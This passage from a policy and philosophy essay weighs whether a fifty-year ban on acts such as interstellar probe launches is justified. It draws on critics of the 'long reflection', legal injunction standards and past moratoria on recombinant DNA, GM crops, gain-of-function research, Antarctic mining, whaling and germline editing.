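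Writers on the long reflection list different acts, which illustrates the second premise. Ord's examples of steps that could determine much of the future include genetically improving human biology and letting people adopt new biological forms. Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* adds contact with alien civilisations and geo-engineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. A country losing its farmland to drought might see geo-engineering as an emergency measure that cannot wait.

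Even items that everybody wants on the list need definitions, and each possible definition benefits somebody. The parties would have to decide whether a lunar factory that makes 95 per cent of its own parts but imports the computer chips counts as self-replicating. They would also have to decide whether "radical self-modification" covers a drug that makes people less anxious and, as a side effect, less willing to argue.

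The power needed to enforce a moratorium depends on the act it forbids. Inspectors could probably spot a large launch site from orbit. They would have to watch clinics to stop people from altering their own brains, and they might have to watch ordinary computers to stop anyone from creating a new mind. A body able to do all this could use the same powers for many other purposes.

The fourth premise holds because, by year fifty of a moratorium, some of the people who most wanted to leave will have died, engineers may have retired without training successors, and children will have grown up in a world that nobody leaves. The argument is therefore sound, but it doesn't favor permission, which would also change the society that votes, and probably faster. Neither option is neutral, so the parties have to ask which choice they could more easily correct.

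### What the critics of the long reflection add

The long reflection would be a far more ambitious moratorium than a ban on launches, and its critics have developed the third and fourth premises furthest. Hanson points out that most irreversible change comes from many small choices that tend in the same direction, rather than from dramatic acts. Within a few decades, these choices can add up to a change that could be reversed only with enormous difficulty. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson thinks such control would deserve the name "world government".

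He also worries that people who had grown up in a static world devoted to discussing values might come to see it as ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Similarly, if the hundred parties needed ninety votes to lift their ban, eleven contented parties could make it permanent.

Hanson's first objection applies much less to a ban on a few acts. He accepts that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and a fifty-year ban on interstellar launches fits that description. His second objection still applies, because the parties could keep renewing even a short ban.

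Stocker points out that removing the risk of nuclear war might require a global government, or a single power that held all the weapons, but whether to live under such a government is one of the questions people were supposed to reflect on first. MacAskill's scenario in which people raise their own intelligence before the reflection has the same problem. The hundred parties have already come through the arrival of transformative AI, so they do not face this problem in full, but whatever they did to survive will still shape their deliberation.

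Stocker also doubts that people think better about values when they are sheltered from ordinary pressures. Supporters of the long reflection point out that even Aristotle defended slavery, and they hope that people with much more time would avoid such mistakes. But Aristotle was defending an institution his own society depended on, and philosophers in a long reflection would belong to a society too. If that society had become safe by creating and destroying trillions of conscious machines, they would have a motive to conclude that such machines did not matter. Stocker adds that a thinker's circumstances can help. Thucydides wanted his history to last for all time, but he could write it only because he had lived through a particular war.

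A ban on both Mars settlements and interstellar probes would deprive the parties of some of the best evidence they could have for their vote. People may learn more from governing a colony on Mars for ten years than from reading about colonies for fifty, and the colonists could come home. This is a good reason to keep the list of forbidden acts short.

Goldstein and Salib object that a long pause would be illiberal. At 3 per cent growth a year, the economy would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years. Growth on that scale would transform society whether or not anyone had finished reflecting, so people could spend 200 years preparing for such a change only by blocking even modest growth. They also suggest that liberal societies have already been reflecting for centuries, through elections, markets and public argument. If that counts as a long reflection, they are unsure what supporters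 of the idea want to add.

The growth argument is weaker over a shorter period. Fifty years at 3 per cent multiplies output by about 4.4, and the parties can ban probes without banning new hospitals. But growth also makes a ban harder to enforce. Suppose a probe programme would take one party's entire annual output when the ban begins. At 3 per cent growth, it would take less than a quarter of a year's output after fifty years, and about one day's output after 200. By then a rich club might afford one. A ban lasting centuries would need either limits on growth or ever closer supervision, so Goldstein and Salib are right about such a ban. They could also be right about a fifty-year ban if AI greatly speeds up growth. At 30 per cent a year, output would grow 360-fold in about twenty-two years.

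A much shorter reflection would avoid many of these problems. Stocker considers whether a powerful enough computer could complete the reflection in days, but notes that people might still make disastrous choices while building it. Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen if a superintelligence finished reflecting in an hour and reached conclusions that most people rejected. Requiring society to obey would be illiberal, but if the AI had to argue for its conclusions like anyone else, it might fail to persuade people.

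### Which mistake is easier to correct

Someone can accept that a moratorium is not neutral and still support it, because the parties can lift a ban later but cannot recall a launch. They would lose the years a mistaken ban lasted, but a mistaken launch could permanently deprive some of them of what they wanted. Quasi-option value measures part of this difference.

This reply works only if the forbidden act would foreclose options. People can evacuate a base on the Moon, so a ban on building one would waste time and protect very little. The loss from waiting must also be small or recoverable. That is true of delaying a launch to distant galaxies, but if a ban denies a dying person a treatment they need, their loss is as permanent as any a launch could cause.

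The parties must also still be able and willing to lift the ban. A ban that never ends would end their chance to settle, as a war would, so they should wait only if the risk of a permanent ban is below the limits worked out earlier. Those limits are about 65 per cent if they expect a perfect report and about 30 per cent if they expect one that is right 70 per cent of the time. If the ban had a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming permanent, the risk would reach about 40 per cent over fifty years, and the parties should wait for the perfect report but not for the weaker one. Over 200 years the risk would be about 87 per cent, which is too high to wait for either.

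Finally, the ban has to restrain everyone. If ninety-nine parties obey it and one launches in secret, they leave the stars to the party least willing to keep its word. But a body strong enough to prevent this might refuse to disband in year fifty, so creating it could also be irreversible.

Interstellar probes meet these conditions better than the other acts, especially if the preparations are large enough to see. The reply is weaker for life-saving changes to the body and successor minds that a laboratory could create in secret.

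### Whether abstaining is neutral

People who support a ban often treat inaction as the default and assume that anyone who wants to act must justify doing so. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suggest a way to check whether this is more than a habit of preferring things as they are. They describe a survey that offered the same six combinations of price and reliability to two groups of Californian electricity customers, one of which had much more reliable service than the other. About 60 per cent of the group with reliable service chose to keep it, and fewer than 6 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. But 58 per cent of the other group also chose to keep what they had. Bostrom and Ord call an irrational preference of this kind "status quo bias".

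Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies to anything that can go up or down by degrees. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce it should explain why the present level happens to be better than the levels on either side. For instance, many people oppose a safe treatment to raise everyone's intelligence, but hardly any of them would like everyone to be slightly less intelligent. The same challenge applies to a moratorium on self-modification, because it keeps people's abilities where they are.

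Opponents of the treatment could answer that evolution has already found the best level, that the change itself would be too disruptive, that the possible losses outweigh the possible gains, or that nobody has a duty to create different people with better lives. Bostrom and Ord do not think any of these answers succeeds for intelligence.

To challenge them further, Bostrom and Ord imagine a poison in the water supply that causes everyone mild brain damage. Doctors offset the damage with a treatment that permanently raises intelligence. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will end up more intelligent than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. But the result is the same as if people had taken the treatment with no poison in the water, so they conclude that there is a strong case for doing that too.

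Bostrom and Ord's reversal test works well against people who think our present abilities are ideal, but supporters of a temporary ban do not have to think so. They can accept that a change might be an improvement and still want people to find out before making it permanent. Bostrom and Ord accept that risk can justify leaving things as they are if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. They also say that the test gives a less definite answer about very large changes, and radical self-modification would be one.

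The same test can help with the length of a ban. Someone who wants it to end in year fifty, and thinks both year forty and year sixty would be worse, should be able to explain why year fifty is best. Similarly, if Party 7 considers any delay intolerable but would spend nothing to launch sooner, it should explain why its present schedule is the right one.

In *Out There No One Has a Right to Die*, Häyry (2026) defends abstention as the starting point for space settlement. He applies the precautionary principle, which he takes to mean that people who want to begin a dangerous activity must first prove they can manage the risk, and that critics need only give a comprehensible reason to worry.

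Häyry's own reasons mostly concern consent. Settlers who changed their minds could return from the Moon in days and from Mars in six to nine months. Nobody could return from a multigenerational voyage to another star, and children born on the way would never have agreed to go. The crew would need enough births to keep the ship running, so he expects its leaders to control who had children. The leaders would also need every worker, so they would not let anyone choose to die.

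Häyry compares joining such a voyage to selling oneself into slavery, which John Stuart Mill thought a free society could forbid. Even if the first crew had a right to make this choice, they could not make it for their descendants. A good life at the destination would not justify what earlier generations suffered on the way. Häyry concludes that people should give up the idea of travelling to the stars.

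In a reply, Firth objects that the precautionary principle is unsuitable for projects that look far into the future because it treats abstention as ethically neutral. He thinks that if space settlement is a moral failure, the fault lies with missions whose planners ignore ethical and social questions, not with exploration itself.

Firth is right about the principle. People who stay around one star also run risks on behalf of their descendants, and nobody has proved that those risks are manageable. If the principle applied to staying as well as leaving, it would forbid both. But Häyry's argument about consent does not depend on the principle, because children born on the ship could complain about their situation no matter who had the burden of proof. The argument is a good one against sending families on such voyages, but it applies less to Party 7's probes, which carry nobody, though any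 people the probes later created on a distant world would be just as unable to leave.

Häyry wants people to abandon settlement for good, so he cannot defend his position by saying that they could lift the ban later. Schwartz (2020), in *The Need for Forbearance in Space Settlement*, offers better support for a moratorium. He thinks people have a duty in principle to settle space so that humanity survives in the long term. But he does not expect settlements to achieve this effectively for the foreseeable future, and he would put scientific exploration first. On this view, abstaining forever would be wrong, but there is no urgent need to start now.

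### How courts decide before they have decided

Judges face a similar choice when one side asks, at the start of a lawsuit, for an order to stop the other side from acting before the trial. Refusing may let the other side do something irreversible, while granting the order may stop people from doing something they had every right to do. Judges have to decide before they have heard all the evidence, and they acknowledge that either choice can cause harm.

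In 1978 the legal scholar John Leubsdorf argued that judges should try to minimise the expected harm from their mistakes. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, turned this idea into a formula. A judge should grant the order if

P × (harm of refusing) > (1 − P) × (harm of granting)

where P is the probability that the party asking for the order will win at trial. The harm of refusing is the irreparable harm to that party if the judge wrongly refuses. The harm of granting is the irreparable harm to the other side if the judge wrongly grants the order.

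The case concerned a maker of surgical staplers that had tried to drop its distributor, which was holding between $10 million and $30 million of unsold stock. Normally the distributor could have waited for the trial and claimed damages, but the manufacturer was insolvent and might never have paid them. The appeals court upheld an order that kept the contract in force. A party whose probes had left for another star would resemble the insolvent manufacturer, because the others could be unable to collect anything even if they won their case.

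Suppose the hundred parties think there is a 30 per cent chance that they will vote against launching in year fifty. If wrongly letting Party 7 go ahead would do the objectors a harm of 100, the expected harm of allowing the launch is 0.3 × 100, or 30. If a wrongful ban would do Party 7 a harm of only 5, the expected harm of a ban is 0.7 × 5, or 3.5, so the parties should impose one even though they will probably end up approving the launch. But if the delay would do Party 7 a harm of 60, the expected harm of a ban is 42, and they should let it launch. The expected harms are equal when a wrongful ban would do Party 7 a harm of about 43.

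Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, argues that this formula leaves out the irreversible gain that a mistaken decision gives to a party who should not have had it. A party that expects to keep anything it takes before the ruling has a reason to take more. Lichtman would therefore add the defendant's undeserved gain to the left side of the formula and the plaintiff's to the right. If a wrongful launch would give Party 7 a gain of 50, the parties should ban it after all. But if a wrongful ban would also give a gain of 10 to those who wanted the stars left alone, the parties should permit the launch.

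| What the parties count | Expected error if they permit | Expected error if they ban | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of 100 and 5 | 30 | 3.5 | Ban |
| Harms of 100 and 60 | 30 | 42 | Permit |
| The same, plus Party 7's gain of 50 | 45 | 42 | Ban |
| The same, plus the objectors' gain of 10 | 45 | 49 | Permit |

Nobody could measure these quantities precisely enough to rely on the last two rows. Posner said judges usually cannot put numbers on the harms, and he was not proposing a new legal standard. Judge Will, in *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, called the formula "intellectually diverting" and noted that the same court had since reaffirmed the traditional approach. The formula is still useful to the parties because, to use it, they must state how a ban would affect Party 7, when they might otherwise have assumed it had no effect.

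A fifty-year ban could also change how people vote on launching. Judges mostly avoid this difficulty because a court order does not usually change what the law says about the dispute. If life without launches makes people content to stay at home, a 30 per cent chance of voting against launching might become 60 per cent, and the ban would seem justified because of a preference it had created. The parties could partly guard against this by recording what people thought, and why, before the ban began.

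American courts have also considered how long a temporary ban can last before it stops being temporary. In the early 1980s, the agency that plans development around Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, banned virtually all building on the most sensitive land for 32 months while it prepared a plan to protect the lake. Landowners argued that the government had temporarily taken their property and owed them compensation.

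In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a temporary moratorium on development is not automatically a taking. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that courts should look at all the circumstances, including how long the ban lasts. He thought that if agencies had to pay for every pause, they might rush their plans or stop using moratoria, and owners would hurry to build before a plan was ready. He wrote that a moratorium of more than a year deserves special scepticism, but he would not call the 32 months in this case unreasonable.

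Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented. He counted almost six years in which the owners could not build, because the restrictions continued after a court blocked the agency's first plan. He also objected to letting so much depend on the word "temporary". A government can repeal a permanent ban and extend a temporary one, so it has an incentive to call its bans temporary if that lets it avoid paying compensation.

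The hundred parties' ban would last almost eighteen times as long as the one at Lake Tahoe. They would need a very good explanation for its length under Stevens's reasoning, and they might owe Party 7 compensation under Rehnquist's, whatever they called the ban.

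## Moratoria that were lifted

The case for banning launches until year fifty assumes that the parties will use the time to learn or agree on something, and will then lift the ban. Governments and scientists have lifted three well-known pauses in biology. These cases show what people gained by waiting, but they can't show how often pauses end, since all three did.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that biologists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to combine genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with bacterial genes. He planned to put some of the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. If the altered bacteria escaped, they might spread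 cancer genes from person to person, and nobody could recall them once they had begun to multiply. Berg postponed the *E. coli* part of the work.

Within two years a new enzyme had made DNA much easier to join, and worried biologists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. Berg chaired its committee. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The committee admitted it was worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

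The eleven people who signed the letter had no power to enforce the moratorium, but *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that every laboratory observed it. Berg and Singer both helped to organise what followed. It probably helped that the signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique. The researchers with the biggest lead were asking for the delay, whereas in the case of the hundred parties, it is Party 7 that wants to go ahead.

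The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or had found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The committee did not specify who would decide when that had happened, but asked for an international meeting early the next year. About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975.

They had learned very little about the hazards by then. Fredrickson points out that the answers would ultimately have to come from the same experiments people were afraid to do. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* concedes that nothing was known about whether bacteria carrying DNA from animals or plants could infect higher organisms.

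The scientists made more progress on stopping the spread. The biologist Sydney Brenner promoted "biological containment", the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. One group designed a safer virus overnight. On the last day Brenner asked for a vote on a sentence ending "the pause is over", and nearly everyone supported it. Four or five people then voted against the conference's full provisional statement, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the original letter. Watson had wanted to resume work without such categorical restrictions.

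The conference sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each level with precautions. These ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench at the lowest level to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out at the highest. The participants still ruled out a few experiments, including any that used toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous organisms.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted these proposals as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only researchers funded by the NIH, but Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that other federal agencies adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced several bills, including one for a total moratorium, but none reached the floor of either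 house in 1977 or 1978.

NIH took seven years to unwind the rules that replaced the seven-month pause, and did not relax them substantially until December 1978. In 1981 it exempted research with the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 per cent of studies. David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but in 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory for institutions NIH funded.

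The fears now look exaggerated. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and that genes had turned out to move between species in nature. If a million experiments cause no harm, we can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of harm from each is below about three in a million. This is good evidence about ordinary experiments but much weaker evidence about the most dangerous ones, which researchers did rarely, behind airlocks or not at all.

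Some of the rules lasted longer than the fear behind them. In August 2026, NIH proposed a policy to replace the guidelines, which were then fifty years old. NIH said in its *Request for Comment* (2026) that it wanted to cover all biohazards while removing red tape for low-risk research.

### The questions Asilomar left out

Berg chose the people invited to Asilomar, and most were molecular biologists who wanted to use the technique. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter asking them to continue the moratorium until the public had more say. Some molecular biologists signed it, but the conference never formally discussed it. Senator Edward Kennedy later complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

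*CRISPR Democracy*, an Issues in Science and Technology essay on the governance of gene editing, argues that the scientists reduced the subject to the risks they understood best, leaving out ethics, weapons and the deliberate release of modified organisms, and hardly considering who would profit. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, thinks the meeting's legacy lies more in this model of scientists governing themselves than in its rules.

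Berg and Singer reply that the organisers left out ethics on purpose, because they had little time and genetic engineering of humans was too speculative to discuss yet. This is a reasonable defence of the agenda for a meeting that lasted less than four days, and a longer list of topics might have prevented any agreement. It is a weaker defence of the guest list, because the scientists had a strong interest in ending the pause and in keeping the decision in their own hands. On the third evening, lawyers warned them about lawsuits and government regulation, and Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to close ranks and finish the job themselves.

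The scientists were mostly right about the danger, but Kennedy's objection was to who had made the decision. NIH partly accepted the point in December 1978, when it added fourteen members to its advisory committee, six of whom were not biologists. If the hundred parties let only those able to build probes decide when to lift a ban, they could expect the same complaint, even if the probes turned out to be harmless.

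### Europe's undeclared halt on modified crops

Deliberate release became an issue again in Europe in the 1990s, when companies wanted to sell genetically modified crops. Opponents feared that the crops would cause allergies, harm insects or pass their new genes to wild plants. The gene transfer would be the hardest to undo, because farmers could not recover the pollen even if they stopped planting the crop.

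The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops after October 1998 without formally deciding to. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified products and tracing them through the food supply. An approval needed 62 of the 87 votes in the council of ministers, and the five countries had 30, enough to block one by themselves. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could approve a crop when ministers were deadlocked, but it did not do so.

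This exit condition was clearer than the one in Berg's letter, and the EU met it. The new labelling and tracing rules applied from April 2004. Later that month, ministers again failed to agree on a type of sweetcorn, but this time the Commission approved it in May.

By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU replied that there was no moratorium. In 2006 a WTO panel found that there had been one, at least from June 1999 to August 2003, and that it had caused "undue delay", which the trade rules on food safety and plant health forbid. It also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it considered.

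The panel faulted the EU for leaving applicants without an answer. The EU could have refused a crop on the basis of a risk assessment, or restricted it provisionally if the evidence was insufficient, but it had to reach a decision. The panel did not rule on whether modified crops were safe, nor did it treat the halt itself as a safety measure, which the EU would have had to support with a risk assessment.

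So a rule can make indecision unlawful without requiring approval. The hundred parties could adopt a similar rule, entitling Party 7 to a reasoned answer within, say, two years. The answer could be no, and the launch would not go ahead by default if the deadline passed. But the WTO's rule had limited force, because the panel reported more than seven years after the five countries' announcement, when the halt was already over.

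Later evidence about health has mostly been reassuring. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that eating modified crops was riskier than eating conventional ones. They also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major problem where farmers relied on a single weedkiller. In 1999 American researchers reported that pollen from insect-resistant maize killed monarch caterpillars in a laboratory, but field studies published in 2001, during the halt, found that the risk to monarchs was negligible. Researchers could do this fieldwork because American farmers were already growing the maize, so Europe was learning from crops grown in a country that had not halted them.

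The EU's moratorium on approving new genetically modified crops did not produce agreement. Ministers remained deadlocked after it ended in 2004, leaving the Commission to decide. In 2015 the EU let each country opt out of growing the crops, and more than half did so for all or part of their territory. This partly settled the dispute by letting each side get its way at home, but the same approach would not work for a self-replicating probe, because launching it for those who wanted it would also impose it on those who did not.

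### The gain-of-function pause

In this dispute, gain-of-function research means experiments that could make a virus more dangerous or better at spreading. In 2011, reports emerged that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered bird flu viruses to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Supporters thought such work could reveal which wild viruses to watch, while opponents feared that an accident could start a pandemic. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting about a year.

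In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants for such experiments to stop them voluntarily. The government's authority came from its funding, so the pause did not bind private laboratories or foreign governments. The pause was to last until the United States adopted a new policy on this research.

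The government commissioned a long study of risks and benefits, and its biosecurity advisers reported in 2016, but nobody settled how dangerous the work was. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby had estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier put the chance below one in a billion. These estimates would justify policies ranging from a permanent ban to no special rules at all.

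In December 2017 the health department introduced a review process, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. A group of officials would examine any proposal "reasonably anticipated" to create an enhanced pandemic virus and advise on whether its benefits justified the risk. The group reviewed only a handful of projects over the following years, partly because the funding agency decided which proposals to send it. In 2023 government auditors found that there was no clear standard for what counted as "reasonably anticipated".

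Nobody has traced an outbreak to the projects that resumed, but there were too few for this to show much. Covid-19 made the dispute far more bitter. In 2016 NIH had decided that coronavirus experiments it was helping to fund in Wuhan fell outside the pause, which illustrates how much a moratorium can depend on how an official reads its definition. No one has shown that those experiments caused Covid-19, and its origin is still disputed.

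In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. He also told them to suspend it elsewhere, at least until the White House science office had written a new policy. The office missed its 120-day deadline. The government's first pause, which began more than ten years earlier, had much the same condition for ending.

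### What the pauses bought

None of the three pauses produced much knowledge about the danger. Reassuring evidence about recombinant DNA came after 1975, when scientists resumed the research under strict rules. The best evidence about modified crops came from fields outside Europe. Estimates of the danger from altered flu viruses differed as much in 2017 as in 2014. This fits the earlier point about quasi-option value, that people gain nothing by waiting for information that only the forbidden act can provide.

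The pauses were better at producing rules, and the choice of exit condition mattered a great deal. A government can meet a condition such as "until we have a policy" by adopting a bad policy, or one that does not address the original disagreement, as the Americans did in 2017. The European condition was easy to verify, but meeting it did not satisfy opponents because labelling had never been their only worry. The Asilomar condition could be met in two ways, and the scientists could use the second because somebody had found a way to make the work safer.

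The hundred parties could look for something similar to biological containment, which worked by making an organism depend on conditions that existed only in a laboratory. Engineers could test a replicating machine on the Moon if it needed a computer chip that it could not make and that the parties supplied in small numbers. The machine could copy itself only as often as the parties allowed, and they would learn things about replication that they could not learn from discussion. They would still have to make sure that nobody gave the machine a way to make the chip.

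## Moratoria that lasted

The pauses on recombinant DNA, modified crops and gain-of-function research each ended within six years, but other bans have lasted much longer. Countries have kept miners out of Antarctica and held the limit on commercial whaling at zero for decades. In most of the world, doctors still may not start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Newer appeals for restraint over geoengineering and mirror life bind hardly anyone.

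### Antarctic minerals

Before they banned mining in Antarctica, the countries that jointly manage the continent adopted a convention in June 1988 that would have allowed it under environmental controls. The convention could take effect only if every country with a territorial claim joined. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, Prime Minister Bob Hawke announced in May 1989 that Australia would not sign. France soon joined Australia in arguing that mining was incompatible with protecting a fragile place that scientists need for monitoring the global environment.

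The other countries soon agreed. In October 1991 they adopted *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, which came into force in January 1998. It prohibits every activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. Countries may inspect one another's stations, ships and equipment. If a year of talks does not settle a dispute about the ban, either side can take it to binding arbitration, or to the International Court of Justice if both have accepted the court's jurisdiction.

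The Antarctic mining ban has no end date, though many people believe it expires in 2048. The rules for changing it loosen that year. Until then, all the countries with voting rights (currently 29) would have to agree to a change. From January 2048, any of them can call a review conference, which could adopt a change by a majority that included three-quarters of the countries that had votes in 1991. The change would take effect once three-quarters of the voting countries had ratified it, including all of the 1991 group. It would also have to come with binding rules on whether and how anyone may mine.

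So each of the 1991 countries has a veto, but not a very secure one. If a conference adopts a change and it has not taken effect within three years, any country may give notice and leave two years later. If most countries wanted to mine and one refused to ratify, the others could withdraw in about 2053 at the earliest. This option to withdraw makes the ban a moratorium, though one that is very hard to end. Daily Maverick's *Antarctica’s mining ban may face meltdown, but let’s pretend everything’s chill* (2023) reports that American negotiators would not sign in 1991 without a withdrawal clause. Their chief delegate, Curtis Bohlen, said that future generations deserved the right to decide.

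The main dispute about breaches arose from the exception for research. In 2020 Rosgeologiya, a Russian state exploration company, announced that areas it had surveyed around Antarctica might hold 70 billion tonnes of oil and gas. Coleman (2024) reports that the company called its work exclusively scientific, and that the British government saw no evidence of a breach. Daily Maverick's *Drunk Bond villain, no passport?* (2026) alleges that the company's survey ship broadcast a false location in 2024–25 while it looked for oil off the one part of the continent that nobody claims. Its evidence includes ship-tracking records, a Russian report to the treaty countries' May 2026 meeting, and the company's expedition diaries, which mention the area's oil, gas or mineral potential nearly twenty times.

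This is one outlet's investigation, and Russia maintains that the surveys are science. Seismic surveys are equally useful for geological research and oil exploration, so even an inspector on board might not be able to tell a survey's purpose. Nobody has started mining, and the treaty countries reaffirmed the ban in 2016 and 2023. But the consensus requirement that protects the ban also makes it hard to add new protections. At the May 2026 meeting, China and Russia blocked special status for emperor penguins, according to The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026).

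### Commercial whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits under a 1946 treaty, voted to cut the limits for commercial whaling to zero from the 1985/86 season. The commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives two of the reasons. Members could not agree on limits because the scientific information was too uncertain, and they also disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all, which better data could not settle.

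The whaling moratorium's exit condition mentioned only data. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* committed the commission to a comprehensive assessment by 1990, after which it would consider other limits. The Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992) still suggested that members might lift the ban the following April. By then, scientists had developed a cautious method for calculating safe catches. When the commission declined to adopt it in 1993, the chair of its scientific committee resigned. The commission accepted the method a year later but has never used it to set a commercial limit, because members could not agree on how to supervise the whalers.

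Changing a limit takes a three-quarters majority, so slightly more than a quarter of the members voting can keep it at zero indefinitely. Hanson worries that a contented minority could prolong the long reflection in much the same way, although in this case many people are glad that it happened.

Whaling countries found several lawful ways to avoid the ban. One was to opt out by objecting in time, as Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did. According to the commission's record of objections, Peru and Japan later withdrew theirs, but Norway and Russia never did, so the ban does not bind them. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

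Japan instead used a clause in the 1946 treaty that lets governments issue permits to kill whales for research, and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the permits for its Antarctic programme were not for the purposes of scientific research. Japan ended that programme and began another. In December 2018, after most of the members that voted had declared that the commission's purpose was conservation, Japan announced that it was leaving. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019 and stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

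As of late 2026, the international catch limit for commercial whaling is still zero. Norway and Japan hunt outside it, but they kill far fewer whales than the fleets of the 1960s did.

### Heritable genome editing

The first calls to hold off editing embryos came partly from companies that edit other cells. In 2015 Edward Lanphier, who chaired an industry body called the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, and his co-authors asked scientists not to modify the DNA of human reproductive cells. They feared a public backlash against treatments that change only the patient, according to Medical Brief's *'Don’t edit the human germ line' call*. That December the organisers of an international summit said that clinical use of such editing would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate, but nobody had the job of deciding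 when society had agreed.

He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, did not wait for deliberation to end. At the second summit, in November 2018, he claimed to have edited the genomes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, 2025). A third edited child was born later. He served three years in prison, China tightened its law, and he has since returned to gene-editing research without government support (Foong, *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, 2025).

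In March 2019, specialists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. They wanted governments to agree not to approve any use unless it met certain conditions, and suggested an initial period of perhaps five years with no clinical use. Governments never made such an agreement. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* describes the disagreement that followed the call.

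In May 2025 Lanphier's old organisation, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, joined two scientific societies in calling for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing (*Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force. But the United States, European countries and much of the rest of the world already ban the practice, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*. The American ban depends on a clause in the annual budget that stops the drug regulator from considering applications, so Congress must renew it each year.

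In 2025, start-ups including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics announced plans to research embryo editing. The three organisations that had asked for a ten-year moratorium responded in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), which rejects the claim that the technology is ready.

In August 2026, Smith and Hunt repeated the call for a moratorium in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*. They cite a lack of medical need, ethical questions that the public has not properly discussed, and unproven safety, including the risk that an edit reaches only some of a child's cells. They want the moratorium to last until there are robust ethical and legal rules worldwide. Established companies have a good reason to support the moratorium, because a scandal over edited babies could damage their existing business, while a start-up with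 no other product has much less to lose.

### Geoengineering

In 2010 the countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, adopted a decision asking governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and its environmental, social, economic and cultural risks have been properly considered. Umweltbundesamt (2019), the German environment agency, explains that the decision exempts small experiments in a controlled setting if they are needed to gather specific data and have passed a thorough risk assessment.

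The 2010 decision that campaigners call a moratorium only "invites" governments to consider it as guidance, according to the text reproduced in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*. The United States has never joined the convention. In a later decision, *Climate-related geoengineering*, countries conceded that existing international rules were an incomplete basis for regulating geoengineering. They reaffirmed the 2010 decision in 2012 and again in 2024, when they also urged one another to implement it, according to ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering.

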